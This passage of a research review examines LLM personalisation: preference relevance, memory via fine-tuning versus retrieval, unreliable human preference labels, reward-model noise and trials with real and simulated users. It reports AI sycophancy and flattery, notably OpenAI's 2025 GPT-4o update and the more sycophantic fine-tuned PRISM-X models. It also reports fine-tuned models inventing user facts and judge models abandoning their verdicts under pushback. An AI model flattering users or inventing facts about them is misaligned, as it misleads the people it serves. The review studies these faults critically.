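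Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the table doesn't support this, because the smallest model has the lowest score. In PRISK, larger Qwen3 models were better at leaving out irrelevant details, with relevance scores rising from 46.8 for the 4B model to 60.0 for the 32B model.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. If $q$ is the request, $m$ the stored preferences and $i$ a possible intention, then

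$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they had that intention. The second is how plausible the intention is, given their preferences. A language model can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner has it rank the possible intentions on each factor and picks the intention whose ranks have the lowest total.

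For the sleep request, the ranks might be:

| Possible intention | Fit with the wording | Fit with past tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm audio | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rhythmic music | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A mixture | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Someone who wanted rhythmic music would probably have mentioned it, so the system recommends calm audio despite the user's usual taste.

On one set of RPEval tests, the share of answers that handled every preference correctly rose from 1.3% to 24.0%. On cases where a large commercial assistant had failed, that share rose from 48.2% to 73.4%, and the share of individual preferences handled correctly rose from 54.8% to 83.4%. The paper's claim to resolve about 80% of these failures is close to the final result, but standard prompting already handled about half of them. Simply reminding the model to consider relevance lowered the share of fully correct answers to 12.6%.

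### Fine-tuning and retrieval fail in opposite ways

The errors described so far come from user information in the prompt. Developers can instead train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on each user's history. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared this fine-tuning with retrieval, using Qwen3-4B.

Fine-tuning captured style better than retrieval. On unseen writing by 50 authors, it made each token about 60% more probable on average, compared with about 6% for retrieval (increases of 0.473 and 0.060 in average log-probability per token).

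Deng then tested factual memory with 50 invented users. Some questions asked for a fact in the user's history, such as the city they live in. Others asked about something the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The correct response to these was to say that the user had not mentioned it.

| Method | Recalled a fact in the history | Recognised that a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|
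| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, told to say when nothing relevant appears | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with the same instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The fine-tuned model usually made something up when it should have said it didn't know. An invented allergy could make an assistant's safety advice wrong. Retrieval avoided this but missed almost two-thirds of the facts in the history. A system that always denied knowing anything would score 0% for recalling facts and 100% for admitting it didn't know, so neither column is meaningful without the other. The average of the two is 67% for retrieval and 62% for fine-tuning with the same instruction, a much smaller difference than the one between 99.0% and 8.7%.

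In a follow-up experiment, Deng switched off part of each adapter in layers 21 to 35 of the model. Recognition of missing facts rose by 33 points, but recall of real facts fell by 20. This suggests that the same weights helped the model both recall real facts and invent false ones, but the change may just have made the model more likely to answer no.

On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning lost its advantage on style, but retrieval still recognised 96.7% of missing facts, compared with 3.0% for fine-tuning. The evidence is therefore stronger for fine-tuning's weakness on missing facts than for its strength on style.

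One solution is to use both methods and choose between them for each question. Deng found that a small classifier that read only the question chose better than one that used the models' confidence. With Llama, it scored 0.718 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while the confidence-based one scored 0.569. This supports the simpler alternative to FPPS, which is to decide from the question whether to use user information.

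### Separating wanted change from unwanted change

One could object that most of these studies count personalisation itself as a fault, since personalised answers are supposed to change with the user. People also don't seem to mind the changes that PRISK penalises. Annotators rated the usefulness of answers from 1 to 5. In the relevance test, adding a profile and memory raised the average rating from 3.1 to 3.6, although the relevance score fell by 46 points. In the sycophancy test, the average rating barely changed, from 3.9 to 3.8.

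The objection is right about PRISK's totals, which the researchers describe as changes in behaviour that may or may not be desirable. But it doesn't justify wrong facts or a verdict on Hegel that reverses depending on the reader's taste. Usefulness ratings can't settle whether a change is desirable either, because someone who enjoys an answer may not know which facts or options it left out.

A better test would pair one user's profile with two kinds of question, one where a detail in the profile matters and one where it doesn't. If the profile says that the user needs a wheelchair, this should affect advice on which of two flats to rent, but not advice on whether to report a colleague who inflates their expenses. People who haven't seen any answers would first decide whether the detail matters to each question. Researchers would then compare answers with the detail, without it and with its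 opposite, and subtract the noise floor. Changes to the advice about flats are wanted if they help, for example by mentioning step-free access, but any change to the advice about the colleague is unwanted. A system would fail the test if it ignored every profile or mentioned the wheelchair everywhere.

Each existing study contains part of this test. DriftLens has a noise floor and questions where the user detail is irrelevant, but no matching set where the detail should matter. RPEval has both kinds of case, and PRISK reverses preferences. A complete test would also score facts and warnings separately, so that a good recommendation could not make up for a false statement.

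Moral and political questions will remain difficult, because a user's values can be a legitimate reason to recommend one course over another. The recommendation can reasonably follow those values, as long as the answer also gives the strongest considerations against it.

### Whether knowing the reason would help

None of these five studies shows that knowing the reason for a preference reduces the harm. They give models users' histories, attributes or preferences, and none compares a model that knows only what a user prefers with one that also knows why. RP-Reasoner comes closest, but it infers what the user wants from a request, not why they hold a preference.

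A reason might help a model decide when a preference applies. "User A prefers formal answers" doesn't indicate when an informal answer would be fine, but adding "because A sends them to clients" suggests that a recipe can be informal. The reason also adds personal information to the prompt, here about A's work, which the model could mention where it isn't relevant. Researchers could test this by giving models the same preferences with and without the users' own reasons, on requests where the preference applies and requests where it doesn't. They would also need to include false reasons, since a model that invents a convincing reason might apply the preference to the wrong requests.

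## Whether people's choices and stated reasons are reliable

Giving a model a user's reason for a preference helps only if the reason is true, and people don't always know why they chose something. Sometimes they had no real preference before someone asked. Psychologists documented both problems decades before chatbots, and since 2025 several research groups have looked for them in the data used to train language models.

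### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices using general theories about what influences people, rather than remembering what influenced them. In one experiment, removing a passage about a messy crib from an extract of a John Updike novel did not measurably change the extract's emotional impact on readers. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact, and people who hadn't read it made similar predictions about its effect.

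A language model has learned the same general theories from text, so its explanation can match the person's own even when both are wrong. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The experiments don't show that people are usually wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would misjudge what influenced them. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. User A would probably know that a greeting was too chatty for a client, but might not notice a habit of picking the answer on the right.

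People can also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the face they were handed had, while others described the face they had picked.

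This effect is called choice blindness. It also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just compared.

A third line of research suggests that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with two bets:

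| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players chose the safer and the riskier of two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

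Developers could meet the same problem when they combine comparisons with ratings, because the two formats may draw attention to different qualities of an answer. The inconsistency disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistent choices, but annotators rarely work under such conditions.

### Swapping the response an annotator chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some comparisons, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it. The 200 justifications fell into four groups:

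| What the justification described | Share |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response the person had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

One person chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. They were then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

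The 91% of swaps that went unreported doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because the system had already recorded each person's choice and real labelling systems don't swap answers afterwards. The page also showed only one response, while many real systems keep both on screen. Some people may have noticed without saying so, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task.

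In about a fifth of the swapped trials, people gave a reason for preferring a response they had rejected. In another third, they wrote comments such as "Good response. I like it", which would teach a model almost nothing. But of the 111 unreported swaps where the justification clearly described one of the two responses, 62% described the one the person had really chosen. Many people evidently remembered why they had chosen it, even with the wrong response in front of them.

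Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they chose later. If that happens with chatbots, an assistant that shows users a mistaken summary of their tastes could change those tastes to match.

Some judge models have a different weakness and accept a false statement about which response they chose. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. This test is easier than the human one because the model's choice and reasons are still in the conversation. When the models had given their choice without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it nearly every time.

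Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but said the other response was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This suggests that a hint about the expected answer in a judge's instructions could override its own assessment. It isn't a label error rate either, because automated labelling doesn't normally include objections to the judge's choice. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

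### Why accuracy can hide bad labels

Wu's third experiment did change the labels. It used 160,800 preference pairs from conversations with an Anthropic assistant and reversed some of the labels at random before training reward models on them. If people prefer a response with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of labels is reversed, that response wins with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, the result is 0.74, and the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. The same response still wins. Accuracy counts only which response wins, so it can stay nearly constant while the gap halves. For the smaller of the two reward models, the results were:

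| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Reversing about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and reversing 33% halved the larger one's.

A smaller gap isn't harmful in itself. Halving every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged and, in reinforcement learning, has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$. A developer can compensate for the smaller gap, but not for the changed rankings in the last column.

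To measure the practical effect, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, picking by score was no better than picking at random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. But the faulty reward model's scores for its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Its scores also tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39).

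Labelling errors did the most damage on pairs of responses with similar scores. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what the model learns, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't obviously support that explanation. Under this loss, a label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite label. That probability is 0.5 for an evenly matched pair, but 0.9 for a reversed label on a pair with a 90% favourite.

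Tests that use random errors may understate the harm from real mistakes if those mistakes are concentrated in closely matched pairs. Wu's evidence for this concentration comes from the judge models, which accepted a false account of their choice more readily when that choice disagreed with the human label.

### Whether there was a preference to record

A reversed label misreports a preference that someone has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether annotators had a preference in the first place. They sort annotations into four kinds:

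| Kind of response | What happened | Example: scores out of 100 for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but answered anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view from whatever stood out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
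| Measurement artefact | The person misread the reply or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person had a real view, perhaps a weak one | 63 and 85 for a reply about whether leaders of insurrections can be good people | Train on it |

The term non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time.

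Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. An annotator sees the same item again later, sees it with different wording, sees the two responses in reverse order, or judges several items that involve the same value. For the first three tests, on a 100-point scale, consistency is the share of $n$ repeated items on which the two scores, $r_i$ and $r_i'$, are close:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - r_i'| \le 15\,\big]$$

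The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These tests can't detect annotators who interpret the question differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will look consistent.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, and 18 of the 44 cases involved greetings or other small talk. The classification depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the reasoning is partly circular.

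More worryingly, people sometimes rate the same request differently when it is reworded. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, includes pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

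The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency adds a bias towards permissiveness as well as noise, and that this bias doesn't average out.

That conclusion may be too strong. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter could favour severe annotators even if their judgements are no better. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

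### When an inconsistent choice is still useful

An inconsistent annotator may simply have a weak preference. If someone picks response X over response Y 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a score gap of 1.1. If that person made nine independent choices, the majority would favour X 95% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices is defensible and often the right way to treat a constructed preference.

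More data won't help in two other cases. Someone with no preference picks X half the time, and extra choices only make the estimate of 50% more precise. An irrelevant feature, such as position, can also bias someone's choices, however many they make. Suppose an annotator with no preference picks the response on the right four times out of five. If X is always on the right, it wins 80% of the time and gets an undeserved lead of 1.4. Randomising its position brings its win rate to 50% and removes the lead.

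Showing responses in random order turns a position bias into noise. This is harder to do for length or confident wording, because they are part of the responses.

### What people say matters and what they rate highly

Even people with stable preferences may not describe them in a way that predicts their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 1,396 PRISM participants. Before using the chatbots, participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. Each then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100.

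The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and the answer's other measured features. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrasing made almost no difference.

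Chen and colleagues measured the attributes in two ways, and people's stated priorities matched their ratings with only one of them. The first method used simple features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. By this measure, people who said factuality mattered did not reward it more. The second method used other participants' opinions of how factual each model's answers seemed, and with it stated priorities did match the ratings. The average link across the seven attributes was 0.00 with the text features and 0.85 with the opinions. The match disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so it didn't just reflect a liking for good models.

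People may therefore know which qualities they value without knowing which features make a response seem to have them. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, whereas the density of numbers and names barely affected how factual an answer seemed. The text measures were crude, though, and better ones might have matched people's priorities more closely.

Reasons given after a choice followed the same pattern. When participants said they chose an answer for its factuality, they usually also rated it as factual, but these reasons had little relation to the measured features of the text. Since participants gave their reasons and ratings together after the conversation, a general liking for the answer could have influenced both. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated this effect with a lecturer who acted warmly in one video and coldly in another. Students who saw the cold version said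 the lecturer's accent and mannerisms had made them like the lecturer less, but their dislike had actually lowered their opinion of both.

Specific requests were a better guide to how much participants valued length than their ranking of the seven attributes, which had no detectable link with it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The true link may be stronger or weaker than estimated, because the software that searched the feedback for requests found only about a fifth of them.

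Participants also differed in lasting ways. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, which matches Fradkin and colleagues' estimate for Arena users. But the median participant had six conversations, which was too few to identify those people reliably. Weights estimated from one half of a participant's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half.

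As a result, personal information did little to predict which answers people would prefer. Starting from a pooled model that ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly, the changes were:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 points |
| Add demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 points |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 points |
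| Add requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 points |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 points |

The best personal information helped with 13 more pairs in 10,000, while the better pooled model helped with 111. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same people, also found only marginal gains from personal data. Larger gains are possible. On other selections of PRISM pairs, P-GenRM and Lee and colleagues' method each beat a pooled model by about two points, using language models and patterns learned from many users. But the results show that a new personalisation method needs to beat a strong pooled model, not just a simple one.

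### Feedback that rewards flattery

Some choices are a poor guide even when they are consistent and the person knows the reason for them. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory of the user worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

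The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update based on the user results. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

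A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was right or merely pleasant. Ghafouri and colleagues' tests wouldn't detect the difference, because someone who consistently likes answers that agree with them will pass. Asking for a reason might not help either, since people may sincerely describe an answer that agrees with them as helpful or accurate.

OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that user ratings were the main cause. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering version of an answer only about half the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Users could then ask for blunter answers, but a system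 that learned their tastes from the same ratings could repeat the mistake for each user.

### Supplementing choices with what would make sense

One response to unreliable choices is to give less weight to those that don't fit a person's history. *More Than What Was Chosen* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this for product recommendations. In its example, someone who usually watches romance and fantasy one day watches an action film, perhaps because someone else was using the account. A romantic fantasy would have fit the person's history better, and the researchers call a preference that fits in this way "coherent".

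For each Amazon purchase, the researchers picked two random products the customer hadn't bought. A language model wrote a reason why each of the three products might suit the customer and scored how well the product fit the customer's history, from 1 to 7. By this measure, about 30% of real purchases had no logical explanation. In 32% to 40% of cases, depending on the type of product, the better-fitting of the two random products scored higher than the real purchase.

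Training then extends DPO from two options to three. Let $g_c$ be the model's implied reward for the purchase, $g_h$ the reward for the random product that fits better, and $g_e$ the reward for the other. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\Big(\!-\log\big(e^{w_{ch}(g_h-g_c)} + e^{w_{ce}(g_e-g_c)}\big)\Big) - \log \sigma\big(w_{he}(g_h-g_e)\big)$$

The first part teaches the model to rank the purchase above both alternatives, and the second to rank the better-fitting alternative above the other. A smaller model adjusts the fit scores and estimates their uncertainty, and each weight $w$, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on the results. If a purchase scores 3 and an alternative 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.08. If the scores are swapped, it is 0.92. An out-of-character purchase therefore has less influence. In practice the effect was much milder, and the plotted weights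 for the purchase against the closer alternative stayed between about 0.47 and 0.53.

Park and colleagues' method ranked the customer's actual next purchase first more often than any of about 20 other methods, by 5% to 61% in relative terms. In a live test, customers clicked on 15.0% of its recommendations, compared with 9.3% for the company's older system and 9.9% for random recommendations. A fairer comparison is with a language model that also showed customers reasons but lacked the new training, which got 13.6%. However, that model had run for only about two weeks.

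These results show that coherence scores help predict what people buy and click, but not that the scores identify what people really want, because the tests use the same kind of behaviour that the researchers consider unreliable. A purchase that looks illogical may be a gift or a replacement for something broken. The coherence score is also an outsider's view of what would make sense, so it can contain the same errors that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations. In a chatbot, this approach could make it harder for users to change their minds, since a new interest looks incoherent at first.

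### Asking better questions

The alternative is to collect better evidence. Chen and colleagues' results suggest asking about concrete features. To decide on length, for example, a system could ask "Was this too long?", since asking whether someone values conciseness in general may not reveal the same thing. Wu suggests recording how confident annotators are and having them state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't invent criteria afterwards to fit the choice. Keeping both responses visible while annotators write their reasons would remove the conditions that made Wu's swaps so hard to notice.

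Repeating questions can show which answers are stable, but testing each person this way is slow. Someone who picks the same response 75% of the time will give matching answers to a repeated comparison 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. A standard statistical test needs about 120 repeated comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At the speed of Peng and colleagues' participants, that is 30 to 50 minutes of extra work per person. Giving each annotator a few repeats and combining the results by question type is more practical. Developers could then leave the question types that get unstable answers out of individual user profiles.

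## What personalisation gains in trials with real users

Researchers have rarely tested with real users whether systems can turn better evidence about what people want into answers they like more. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Only two studied real end users, while 18 used synthetic users and 17 used judge models. Two larger trials with real people appeared in 2026, and both found that information about the individual made little difference to most outcomes.

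### Why a simulated user can flatter a method

The language model that plays a simulated user usually follows a written profile. If the personalised assistant gets the same profile, the test mostly shows that two models read it the same way. Suppose a profile names the style a person prefers and is right about 70% of people. The assistant follows it, and a simulated user with the same profile picks the assistant's answer over one in the other style 90% of the time. Real people, who also pick the style they prefer 90% of the time, would choose the assistant's answer in

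$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

or 66% of cases. If the profile were right about only half of them, the real figure would fall to 50%, but the simulated one would still be 90%.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar gap with a tool that writes literature reviews for researchers. The tool infers a profile from papers the researcher selects, then suggests ways to adapt the review. Judge models with access to a synthetic user's information preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real users liked both kinds about 60% of the time. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all five did prefer the finished personalised review. But in later interviews, 21 researchers found nine kinds of error that the judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise. Judge models asked to predict these researchers' satisfaction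 never did better than always guessing the most common answer.

Judges can also reward responses that only appear personalised. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to write as if it knew the user well raised its personalisation scores, even though the model had no information about any user.

Synthetic conversations also make the earlier steps look easier. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check what a model inferred about users from their chats. Inferences from real conversations were more often doubtful or wrong than those from synthetic ones. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user "is learning French". People judged the final personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while judge models scored them too highly.

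### PRISM-X: four models and 530 returning users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. In September 2025, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | What it had learned or been told |
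|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing from PRISM; an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B |
| Prompted | The user's demographics, with or without a written summary of their preferences |
| Pooled | Everyone's PRISM choices, through DPO |
| Individual | Everyone's PRISM choices, plus a learned vector for each user |

GPT-4o wrote the summaries from each user's demographics, past conversations and ratings, and statement of how an AI should behave. The prompted model was Llama 8B or Llama 70B, chosen at random for each participant.

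The individual model represents user $u$ as a mixture of ten components that all users share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Training fits both the components $V_k$ and each person's weights $w_{u,k}$. Half of the loss is DPO with the user's own vector in front of the prompt, and the other half is DPO with a generic vector that can be used for new users. The vector takes up the space of ten tokens, while the prompt containing the summary averages 581 tokens.

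Participants held four sets of conversations, one on a subject of their choice, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. The wellbeing topic was new to the study. Each time, they wrote one opening message, saw the four models' replies side by side in random order and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. Finally, they gave the most they would pay for a week's subscription, between $0 and $10, though no money changed hands.

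| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the individual model's lead over the generic one. The individual model's extra 1.46 rating points were statistically significant. Its leads in first choices and payment narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the final rankings showed no clear difference. The shares in the table imply that the individual model would have won about 53% of the time if people had compared only these two models' first replies.

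Part of this small lead comes from longer replies. The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the individual model's rating lead over the pooled one halves to about 0.7 points, and the two have identical odds of being ranked first. The adjustment may overcorrect, since people who like a model talk to it for longer. The first choices avoid that problem, and in them the individual model kept a small advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model did not.

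Short answers also largely explain the poor result for prompting. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, so commercial assistants with memory may do better. The prompt's content seems to have mattered. Responses received an average rating of 59 when the prompt included a preference summary and 52 when it included only demographics. That gap is larger than the individual model's lead over the generic one.

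The gain from individual training may be small because the pooled model can already adapt to the prompt. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, the model can learn that without knowing who is asking. Out-of-date preferences are a less likely explanation. When participants saw the statement they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When allowed to edit the statement, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways. Seeing their old answer probably encouraged people to keep it. The study shows that stated preferences were stable, but it did not repeat the original comparisons, so it does not show whether people would still make the same choices.

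### How well simulated users matched the real ones

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, statement about AI behaviour and description of their values. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the real person's conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of models in the same order |
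|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The last row compares each person's ratings with their ranking of the same conversations, so it shows how consistent people were with themselves.

For the group as a whole, the simulated and real results correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. A correlation this high is easy to get with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. The simulated users who read real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, while real users ranked them the other way round. This is the comparison that measures the benefit of personalisation.

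In this trial, simulated users with their own conversations still ranked the prompted model last, even though they shared information with it, so a shared profile does not always inflate a score. Other biases were stronger. These simulated users ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time and the last model listed as best 7.2% of the time, while real people chose each of the four positions between 23% and 29% of the time. Random ordering removes most of this bias from the averages but not from any one person's ranking.

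Simulated users also conversed differently from real ones. They praised the assistant more, volunteered more about themselves and often recited their profiles, which gave every model information that only some were supposed to have. They talked about remote work and universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion and immigration. GPT-4o is now an old model, and simulators trained on real users' messages may do better. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and still found a clear gap. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of realistic behaviour, compared with 92.7 for humans.

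### Feedback between users and models

Both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the other two. They were also more inclined to act like a friend rather than a tool, which Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, and this held after adjusting for length. Training on those ratings could therefore strengthen the traits again. The trial didn't test this, because nobody retrained the models on the new ratings.

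The researchers also looked for feedback within conversations. GPT-5.4 scored every message from 1 to 10 for each trait, and two regressions then predicted each side's score from the other's latest message:

$$U_t = a + b\,M_{t-1} + c\,U_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = a' + b'\,U_t + c'\,M_{t-1}$$

$U_t$ is the user's score in round $t$ and $M_t$ is the model's score in its reply. If $b$ and $b'$ are both positive, each side's behaviour predicts more of the same from the other. For conversations with the fine-tuned models, the results were:

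| | Model to user, $b$ | User to model, $b'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, real users | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| Sycophancy, simulated users | 0.057 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, real users | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Relationship-seeking, simulated users | −0.016 (not significant) | −0.084 |

Both traits were mutually reinforcing with real users. A test with simulated users would not show this pattern, because the model pulled back when those users became more effusive.

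But the loop is weak. A one-point rise in the model's sycophancy predicts a rise of 0.057 in the user's next message and, through that message, $0.057 \times 0.151 = 0.009$ in the model's next reply. The model's own previous score is a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.39. These are correlations, and a change of subject could affect both the user and the model.

### Five days of personalised advice

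PRISM-X measured what people liked within a single session. Google DeepMind's trial, which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- **Control.** The chatbot remembered nothing from earlier days.
- **Memory.** It received a running summary of the person's previous conversations.
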